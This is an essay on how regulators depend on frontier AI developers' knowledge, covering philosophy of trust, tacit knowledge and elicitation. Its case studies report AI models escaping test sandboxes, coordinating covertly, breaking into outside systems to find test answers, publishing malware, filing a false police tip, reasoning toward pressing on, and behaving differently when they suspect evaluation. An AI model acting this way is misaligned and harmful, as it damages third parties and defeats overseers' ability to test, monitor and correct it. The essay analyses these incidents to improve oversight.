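# How regulators depend on what frontier AI developers know

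## What does it mean for a regulator to depend on a developer's knowledge?

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. A few companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These frontier developers hold most of the technical knowledge about what the models can do, how they fail and how well their safeguards work. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have set up public bodies to oversee the developers. Officials there have to make decisions about the models, and much of what they know about them comes from the developers. Philosophers call this position epistemic dependence, which means having good reason to believe something only through another party whose evidence one cannot check.

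### From training to release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text and computer code, and that this simple task produces surprisingly broad abilities. They then train the model further, using people's ratings and automatic scores, until it follows instructions and carries out tasks.

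The developer's staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Good testing requires elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and extra training to bring out what the model can do. Without elicitation, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. Sometimes a government institute or a third-party evaluator (an organisation that is neither the developer nor part of the state) also tests the model before release, which is called pre-deployment testing. Meanwhile, the developer's own staff may already be using the model for programming and research. This internal deployment can happen whether or not the public ever gets the model. The developer can release the model through a chatbot, through an interface that other companies' software can call, or by publishing its weights (the numbers set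 during training) for anyone to download.

Developers produce a few standard types of document. A safety framework sets out in advance which dangers the developer will test for and how it will respond to the results. A system card, or model card, is released with a model and describes it, its tests and its safeguards. A risk report presents the developer's argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. California's frontier AI law of 2025, known as SB 53, also requires a "transparency report", which developers may fold into a system card, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In it, large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe what part third parties played. In all of these documents the developer is reporting on its own models, and the version that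 outsiders read may have gaps because developers redact some material first.

### Who does the overseeing

Five public bodies matter most here.

- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission lists evaluating models, requesting information and applying sanctions among its powers.
- The UK AI Security Institute evaluates advanced AI systems for the British government and helps exchange information about them. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, listed these as its planned tasks when it was still the AI Safety Institute.
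- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within the standards agency NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
- California's Office of Emergency Services takes in reports of critical safety incidents and, in confidence, large developers' summaries of the risks from internal use, under the statute as Counsel Stack reproduces it.
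- A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee and enforce the state's RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The American centre recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the title of its official NIST page. President Trump had signed an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence"; Dinner (2026) describes the order's effects at NASA in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. The centre is small. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two of the other bodies are new to the work. The EU office could begin enforcing only on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing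 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

### Hardwig on relying on experts

The classic account of epistemic dependence is *Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985). Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer, but he has none of the evidence. He holds many other beliefs in the same way, and life is too short to collect the evidence for all of them. He asks whether this makes him irrational.

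He thinks not. Suppose person A has done the research and has evidence for some proposition p. Person B has not, but has good reasons to think that A has good reasons for believing p. Then B also has a good reason to believe p, though of an odd kind. B's evidence is that A has the training and carried out the inquiry, which adds nothing to the case for p itself. And if A took p from somebody else, the chain of trust has to end with a person who holds the evidence, or nothing supports p.

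B may be unable to do the research, judge whether A's evidence is good, or even understand it. Hardwig holds that B's belief can still be rational. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and we would have to accept the strange conclusion that people become less rational as their society learns more.

Hardwig goes further and argues that deferring is often more rational than judging for oneself. Someone who insisted on judging everything personally would end up with crude and untested beliefs, and it takes an expert to say whether a layperson's objection is a good one. Scientists also have to defer to one another. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps another 50, and analysing a third of the data took one group about 60 more. Many of the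 authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. If physicists have to take one another's word to know anything new, an official who takes a physicist's word is doing nothing disreputable.

But Hardwig allows an exception, which may be the most important part of his paper for regulators. A layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who is not "a disinterested, neutral witness", who is lying, or who is covering for colleagues. A frontier developer has a great deal of money riding on the claim that its model is safe to release, so the regulator needs some reason beyond the developer's expertise to think that it investigated properly and is reporting what it found. Hardwig adds that bias does less damage among equals, because they can test each other's arguments and detect the bias. He does not apply this to regulators, but I think it follows directly that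 a regulator whose staff could have run the tests themselves has less reason to worry about the developer's motives.

A regulator can ask a third-party evaluator about a developer, just as a patient can ask other doctors about a cardiologist. This helps, but Hardwig notes that it extends and refines the regulator's reliance without ending it, since the regulator now trusts the evaluator about the developer. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests that policymakers who cannot judge a technical claim should ask whether they can make sense of the arguments, which experts seem more credible, which side more experts support, what interests are involved and how good the experts' track records are. For an unreleased model, policymakers can still consider interests and track records, but counting experts is close to useless if everyone who has studied the model works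 for the company that made it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Hardwig's account allows for a position between the two, in which a regulator has evidence about the developer because it has looked into the developer's methods and past accuracy.

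### A test for dependence

Hardwig writes about belief, but officials have to make decisions, usually by a deadline, so a usable test of dependence should include that deadline. A regulator depends on a developer for a claim if its reason to believe the claim comes directly or indirectly from the developer and it cannot check the claim before it must decide.

Car safety regulation does not meet the first half of this test. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, as ABC News describes, and government researchers analyse the data. The agency does not rely on the manufacturer for what it believes about those crashes.

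Suppose a developer reports its model's score on a public test, and the model is already on sale. The regulator's staff could buy access and rerun the test in a week, so the regulator depends on the developer for that claim if its decision is due tomorrow, but not if it is due in a month. If the model has not been released, the staff cannot rerun the test without the company's cooperation or a legal power to get access, so a longer deadline may not help.

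The same regulator may be able to check one claim about a model and have no way to check another, so "regulators depend on industry" is too broad to be much use. Dependence also varies in degree. When an evaluator tests a model for a few days, using access that the developer arranged, the regulator's reason to believe the result depends partly on the evaluator and partly on the developer.

### Facts, interpretation, concepts and people

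Most obviously, regulators depend on developers for facts. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems a company has, what those systems can do or what staff use them for. The paper also describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts such as the computing power used in training to show that a law covers a model, but may have no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

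A regulator can also depend on the developer to interpret facts it already has. Suppose a company hands over the complete record of a test in which its model failed 90 of 100 hacking tasks. The model may be bad at hacking, or the testers may have done a poor job of drawing out its abilities. The people who ran the test are best placed to say which, and they work for the company. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes current oversight as mainly retrospective and based on "information and analysis provided by the regulatee". It warns that without expertise, authority and sufficiently complete information, reviewers may end up checking formal compliance and controlling very little.

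A regulator's dependence on a developer for concepts is harder to notice because it comes from how the regulator's question is framed. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But according to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and has developers explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage such risks. An official who reads the answers therefore gets the developer's own categories, thresholds and idea of an adequate safeguard.

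Regulators can also depend on developers for people. Much of the skill of working with frontier models is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully put into words, and most of that work happens at the companies. *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal for government rules, had 24 authors, seven of whom listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. This is a mild case of dependence, because the other 17 came from elsewhere and the paper argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough, which is not a typical company position. A regulator would be fully dependent if it could not staff a decision without people whose knowledge came from the developer.

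### Information asymmetry and capture

Dependence is easy to confuse with information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision holds relevant facts that the other lacks. Kolt and colleagues write of an "inherent information deficit between industry and government" and list what developers could report to reduce it, including details of current and upcoming training runs, the results of safety tests, near misses, safeguards and the company's internal risk management. Complete disclosure could close the asymmetry, but the regulator might still be unable to confirm that the reports were true or to work out what they meant. Kolt and colleagues allow for this when they ask that government recipients have the technical competence to analyse the information and draw conclusions from it.

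Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, through interest, information or shared outlook. A regulator can depend on a developer's knowledge without being captured, because capture also requires a distorted outcome. According to ABC News, some critics of the American centre's new reporting line to the White House fear that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the tech industry. That would be capture even if the centre had run every test itself. A budget of $10 million may well make the centre dependent, but it does not distort any finding. Dependence can make capture easier by shaping what officials think to ask. Evidence of dependence concerns whether officials could have checked what they were told, while evidence of capture concerns whose interests the decision served and why.

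A regulator can have good reason to depend on a developer's knowledge, and can make the right decision by doing so. Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives no real help to someone trying to make a nerve agent. Officials have two weeks to object to the release and no access to the model, so they depend on the developer's report. They read the developer's methods, ask an outside chemist whether the test tasks were sensible, and note that outside tests later confirmed the developer's last five reports. They let the release go ahead. Months later, independent testers get access to the model and find that the report was correct.

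Now suppose the developer's testers had missed an ability that better elicitation would have brought out. The officials have the same methods to review, the same chemist and the same five good reports, so they make the same decision, but this time it is wrong. Hardwig grants that B can have good reasons to believe p even when p is false or A's own reasons are poor. The officials cannot tell the two cases apart in time to act on the difference. On claims like this one, their accuracy depends on how well the developer understands its own model.

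## Do frontier developers understand their own models much better than outsiders do?

Frontier developers have far better records of their models than anyone else, and they largely decide who may experiment on a model before its release. Their lead is smaller in explaining why a model behaves as it does. They have more information than outsiders for predicting how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that their predictions are still poor.

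### What only the developer holds

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), a study of lawsuits over AI and other automated systems, lists seven things that AI companies have and the people challenging them usually lack. Regulators are short of the same things, although they may have legal powers that plaintiffs don't. The right-hand column below gives an example of a question that each one helps answer.

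| What the developer holds | What it includes | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, outputs and activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) | Would the model act differently if one detail of the situation changed? |
| Data | Training text, human feedback, test sets | Did the model see the answers to this test during training? |
| Documentation | Records of design decisions | Which safeguards did the company consider and reject? |
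| Logs | Records of what the model did in use | Has the model already done this to somebody? |
| Expertise | People who can build and test models | Does a low score mean a weak model or a weak test? |
| Compute | Processing power for large experiments | Does the result hold up over thousands of repeats? |
| Infrastructure | Internal tools for running and searching | Which of these million records should someone read? |

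A company could in principle hand over copies of its models, data, documents and logs. Expertise, computing power and internal tools are harder to transfer, and some of the expertise is hard even to write down. Cen and colleagues think these get too little attention in debates about access. In the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines to search its training data. The *Times* worked on this for more than 150 hours. Then the newspapers lost all the programs and search results stored on one of the machines, and the two sides blamed each other. The *Times* concluded that OpenAI was in the best position to search the data.

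Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another. An outsider with limited access to a model can partly compensate with fuller documentation and enough computing power to run systematic tests. But documentation is a weak substitute for access to the system itself. In one of their examples, auditors examined the source code of a DNA-matching program and found that it left out some weakly informative genetic data. This choice was not apparent from the documentation, and it later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had the code only because a court had ordered its release. Courts declined to order disclosure for a similar program, TrueAllele, in 21 of 24 cases.

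These lawsuits concern systems already in use, so the plaintiffs at least know the systems exist. A regulator may also need to know about models that nobody outside the company has heard of.

### Three meanings of "understanding"

Understanding a model can mean knowing how it was made and what it has been doing since, being able to explain its behaviour, or being able to predict what it will do in new conditions.

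Developers can know how they trained a model without knowing why it behaves as it does. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model to put security flaws into the code it wrote. The model then also suggested that a user who was having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin. The researchers knew what extra training they had given the model, but this did not explain why training on insecure code would affect its advice about a marriage. Hadfield and Koh call the workings of neural networks "still largely mysterious".

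Regulators need different kinds of understanding for different decisions. They mostly need a prediction when deciding whether to allow a release, but to investigate an accident they need an explanation and records, and developers are strongest on records.

### Knowing what a model has done

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, detected an AI agent breaking into its systems. It announced the attack on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not know at the time who was responsible.

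OpenAI's records showed that it had been testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards turned down. The models escaped from the sealed test environment and looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face's servers. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July started an investigation, which connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI disclosed its part the next day.

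This is good evidence that developers understand their own models much better than outsiders do. Hugging Face watched the attack on its own servers but could not tell where it came from, while OpenAI found the source within about a day of starting to look. But OpenAI did not start looking until three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. On 12 May, an agent left the first message on what became an unauthorised message board, and in late May an internal team noticed activity on the board and forbidden internet access. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security staff repaired the affected system and testing resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests.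 The company later found that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Referring to what "OpenAI knew" in June is therefore misleading, because one team had information that the people responsible for acting on it lacked.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems, the earliest from April. Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests had wrongly believed that the test machines could not reach the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

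Anthropic's search had also missed a set of transcripts, which its staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no more cases of similar severity.

The next disclosure, on 9 October, concerned less serious behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites and submitted a sensitive form they should have left alone. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

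In one of these cases, which became well known, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip on 18 July to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. It was taking a test in which it had to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic had found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

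| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | From 11 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | By 9 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

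Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to tell the police. The Hugging Face incident and the three break-ins that Anthropic found in July also took longer to discover than to disclose. The table can't show that developers usually report promptly, because the companies supplied most of the dates and any incident that a company discovered but kept quiet about would be missing. But it does show that a developer can hold the record of an event for months without anyone there knowing it happened.

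### Explaining why it did it

Anthropic's work on break-ins by its own models gives an unusually detailed picture of how much of a model's behavior a developer can explain. In the most worrying case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 was told that it was in a simulated hacking exercise with no internet access. It reached the real internet anyway and published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed. Throughout, its written reasoning mostly described its surroundings as a simulation.

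In July, Anthropic more or less accepted this reasoning. It wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that account and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

Two experiments in particular had changed how the incident was understood. In one, Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably did. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning only about 1% of the time.

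In the other, the researchers reran the model from a point shortly before it committed to its plan and changed the evidence it saw. When there were stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it was using a live system on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

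An outsider could have reached this conclusion only with the transcript, the model and the means to restart it at any chosen point. So the developer also has an advantage in explaining its model's behavior. But Anthropic's researchers found no definitive cause of the biased reasoning, even after examining training data and models going back to the Claude 4 series. They found examples of biased reasoning in training, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that the training was not directly rewarding it.

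A company with access to a model's weights can use interpretability tools to try to work out what the model's internal computations represent. Anthropic used two such tools on these incidents. One produces a paragraph describing what a set of activations seems to mean, which can include made-up details. The other measures how closely an activation matches the typical activation before a given word, so it yields only scores for single words. Together, the results "weakly suggested" that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

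Anthropic's researchers put more trust in reading the model's reasoning and asking it follow-up questions, because they have the most experience with those methods. Both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly, and relying on the model's reasoning had misled the company in July. Asking follow-up questions is the method closest to what an ordinary customer can do. At least in this investigation, having the weights did not give Anthropic a reliable way to tell what the model was thinking.

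OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face incident also improved over time. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models going to extreme lengths to find the solutions to a test. By late August the company had found that most of the agents already had the right answer. They had kept going because they had read about a stricter version of the test online and wrongly thought OpenAI was using it.

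OpenAI could also see which tasks had caused the trouble. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Nobody without the company's logs could have worked that out. OpenAI says it believes the agents, which were supposed to work alone, picked up the habit of cooperating from other training in which agents were meant to work together.

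### Predicting what it will do next

Developers seem to know least about how a model will behave in the future, which is what a regulator would most like to know. Anthropic says that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as what later emerged. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules, because nobody had thought of it. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

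The company has since built a replica of the Mythos 5 incident. In the replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The apparent improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was a simulation. Their behaviour there may not predict what they would do to a real company.

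More realistic tests would help, but models sometimes realise they are being tested. Upstox reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was being evaluated, and that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" on its behaviour, which generally became more compliant when the model suspected a test. Anthropic did not think this was keeping it from learning about important problems with the model, but at that point it had not yet found the January break-in, which involved an early version of the same model. This suggests that Anthropic was too confident about having found the important problems. The break-in went unnoticed because nobody had read the right logs, so it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything.

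Developers are better at predicting the effect of small changes to a situation they have already studied. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder, just before its next action, to stay within the task. It stopped in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and never without a reminder. In a repeat of its test, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Results like these are useful for choosing safeguards, and outsiders could not have got them for an unreleased model. But each company ran its experiment after learning from an incident what to look for.

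There is no sign that outsiders would have predicted any of this either. The developers' main advantage in prediction is that they can run more tests earlier, and its value depends on whether they think of the right ones.

### What outsiders noticed first

Outsiders have found some problems before the developers did. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's models without knowing whose they were. PyPI, the public software library where Mythos 5 published its malicious package, automatically removed the package within about an hour, long before anyone at Anthropic knew it was there. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In September, Anthropic had not yet assessed the transcripts from that test itself.

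These few cases don't show how often outsiders find faults that developers miss, or that outsiders understand the models better. Hugging Face and PyPI were protecting their own systems, which they know better than OpenAI or Anthropic does, and neither needed a theory of how language models work. The British institute had run a different test. An outsider who knows much less about a model overall can still find something its developer has missed by looking somewhere else.

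### When the developer does not know either

A regulator that relies on a developer usually assumes that Hardwig's chain of trust ends with somebody at the developer who has the evidence. In several of these incidents, the evidence was in a log that nobody had read, and for some questions nobody has the evidence.

Suppose that on 17 July 2026, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, a regulator with unlimited legal powers had asked every frontier developer whether its models were responsible. OpenAI's managers could honestly have replied that they knew of no connection. That answer would have misled the regulator even though it fully disclosed what the company's leaders knew.

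A regulator could have demanded the raw logs instead, but it would then have had to find the answer in them. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, an automatic filter first picked out 9.2 million, and Claude then reviewed those. A regulator would need comparable computing power and tools to do the same, and might well end up using a developer's model to read the transcripts. When facts sit unread in company records, requiring companies to search those records is likely to achieve more than requiring them to report what they already know. Even under a same-day reporting rule, the Philadelphia police would have learned of the false tip only nine days sooner, because Anthropic did not know about it before then.

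A duty to search does not help with questions that no record can answer. For example, a regulator might reasonably ask whether Anthropic's newest models would attack a real company if a test environment leaked again. Anthropic's best evidence is the figure of about 30% from its replica, and the company has doubts about what that figure means. Access to all of Anthropic's files would not give the regulator a better answer.

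A regulator would still have to decide what to allow, but it could make that decision depend less on understanding the model, for example by requiring sealed test environments and sending inspectors to check them. Anthropic believes that its four break-ins would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An engineer can test whether a machine is connected to the internet without knowing why a model does what it does. Such a check would probably have caught Anthropic's mistake, but it might not have caught OpenAI's problem, because OpenAI had given its models no direct internet access and they got out through a software flaw that was unknown until they found it.

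## What do developers know that a written report cannot pass on?

Developers can easily describe in a report how to seal off a test machine, but it is much harder for them to write down how to get a model to perform at its best in a test, or how to tell that a score is wrong. Some of that knowledge is tacit, so even a complete and honest report would leave it out.

The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. Riding a bicycle is the everyday example. Most people who can ride can't say how they do it, and nobody teaches children to ride from a list of instructions, as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). The two sociologists define tacit knowledge, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, as knowledge that "has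 not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The "perhaps" matters because a regulator can order a company to write down what its staff haven't bothered to write, but the order achieves nothing if they can't put it into words.

### Lasers that nobody could build from the papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment was fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed the people involved.

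Nobody interviewed had got a laser to work using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or by hiring someone who had worked there.

Visits often failed too, because the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them. A Canadian scientist realised only from experience that another group's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people at the time thought insignificant. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British group found this impossibly difficult and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. But a second British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group built one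 using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

The papers left out some information that they could have included. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Competing laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. One later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it still telephoned the authors first, and changed the electrode material as a result.

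A regulator with legal powers could have forced the laboratories to hand over what they were holding back, but it could not have learned from them that the transformer mattered, because the transformer's owners did not know this.

### What bomb designers could not put in a textbook

For a 1995 study of nuclear weapons design, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines and the results of earlier test explosions, but they still relied on what they called judgment, a feel for what would work and for which parts of the programs to trust. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. The interviewees said that a new designer with a background in the right physics took five years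 to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully.

The study also reports that the Soviet team took four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the original project, even though the spy Klaus Fuchs had given them a detailed diagram and description. Britain took five years, with scientists who had worked on the American bomb.

This evidence is weaker than Collins's. Both countries had to produce plutonium as well as design a bomb, so skill explains only part of the delay. MacKenzie acknowledges that some designers had a reason to stress judgment because they were arguing against a nuclear test ban, and that simpler bombs may need less judgment. Later nuclear states also seem to have succeeded with their first test explosions. This suggests that outsiders can recreate the missing knowledge if they have enough time and money, but regulators of frontier AI usually have little of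 either.

### Doing the work and talking about it

Collins later worked with Robert Evans on how much an outsider can learn about a field without practising it. They call the ability to do the work contributory expertise, and the ability to talk competently with those who do it interactional expertise. A review of their book in American Scientist describes Collins himself as the prototype of an interactional expert. After long study of physicists searching for gravitational waves, he could discuss their subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he could not do their experiments or mathematics.

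For a regulator, the expertise needed depends on the task.

| Task | Expertise the regulator needs |
|---|---|
| Check that a developer has published the documents the law requires | Neither |
| Question a developer about its risk report | Interactional |
| Weigh a disagreement between a developer and an outside evaluator | Interactional, with advice from someone who has run similar tests |
| Check that a test machine cannot reach the internet | Contributory, but in computer networks |
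| Measure what a new model can do | Contributory |
| Decide whether a low score means a weak model or a weak test | Contributory |

Regulators with only interactional expertise can talk competently with specialists but cannot do their work. They can still be very useful. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, government scientists were reluctant to take advice from sheep farmers, who knew far more about how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills. Collins and Evans argue that the scientists needed to learn enough to absorb what the farmers knew, but that the farmers did not need to learn the science. Similarly, officials with interactional expertise could combine what model testers, biologists and security engineers know.

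Collins and Evans also think that people who have done hands-on work in a related science manage scientific projects better, because they know what such work involves. An official who had tested last year's models would therefore be better at questioning a developer about this year's than one who had only read about such models.

### One setting, two conclusions

A regulator is most likely to need contributory expertise for elicitation. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the effect of changing one setting in its hacking tests, the token budget, which limits how much text a model can process on a task before the test stops.

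The institute measured each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which the model has an 80% chance of success. When the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least eight hours, a full working day. If its officials saw only the test with the smaller budget, they would put the best model's horizon at two hours and not require the safeguards. If they then relied on AISI's earlier estimate, also based on the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, they would conclude that they had about nine months, or two doublings, to prepare. In fact, the model would already be well past the limit. They would also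 underestimate the pace of progress, because for models of the past year the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

The hours are rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, and the tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. But AISI used the same tasks at both budgets, so these limitations probably don't explain a sevenfold difference.

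Extra budget does not always help much. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the research paper behind AISI's article. Going beyond the usual budget added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, which contains hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions. It added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical reasoning, and on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming. The paper describes the results of its simple methods as a lower bound on what the models can do.

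The expertise lay in suspecting that the token budget mattered, as with the laser's transformer. The number itself is easy to write in a report, so it is not tacit knowledge. According to AISI, extra budget had rarely changed results in the past because models soon got stuck, but from November 2025 new models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more. An official who learned from an honest report in early 2025 that small budgets were enough would have been wrong about those models.

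McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, even a reader with no testing experience can see that the model might do better with a larger one. A score that has levelled off is harder to interpret. On The Last Ones, a long simulated cyberattack, the scores of both the oldest and the newest of five models levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the oldest had reached the limit of its ability, while the newest was completing most of the steps. Time limits can also make a score level off when the model could have gone further.

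### Misleading scores, failed experiments and familiar models

Testers also have to choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work into steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds were 14 percentage points apart when every failed run counted as a wrong answer. But a software fault had spoiled many runs, mostly with the two better scaffolds, and excluding those runs widened the gap to 28 points. Part of the gap may exist because one scaffold had a different web browser. Still, anyone who saw only the first set of scores would have had little reason to suspect that a fault had halved the measured gap.

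A score can also be too high for the purpose. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without that feedback. Which result is more relevant depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but someone trying to make a toxin may not find out for a long time. A tester has to know both the test and the threat to choose between the two results.

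Developers' staff also know which methods they tried without success. This knowledge is rarely tacit in the strict sense, since they could write it down, but a report on the final test may not mention it. Starace published his predictions before he ran his tests, so readers can see which ones failed. He predicted that the most capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, and that a scaffold that plans first would do better on tasks involving files. Neither prediction held up. A regulator could likewise ask developers to file their testing plans in advance, which would reveal many failed attempts.

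Knowledge gained from long experience with one model is harder to put in a written report. In Starace's tests, a scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles beat the standard one on the harder tasks with Anthropic's models, but not with Google's or OpenAI's, so a general guide to scaffolds would have been wrong for one group or the other. People who have worked with a model for months are more likely to know what suits it, and before release nearly all of them work at the company that made it.

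### How much can shared code pass on?

Much of this know-how is eventually written down. AISI, the British institute, published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* in July 2025 and announced in June 2026 that it was releasing parts of the software behind its evaluations. Code can pass on more than a report because it includes settings that its writers might not have thought to mention.

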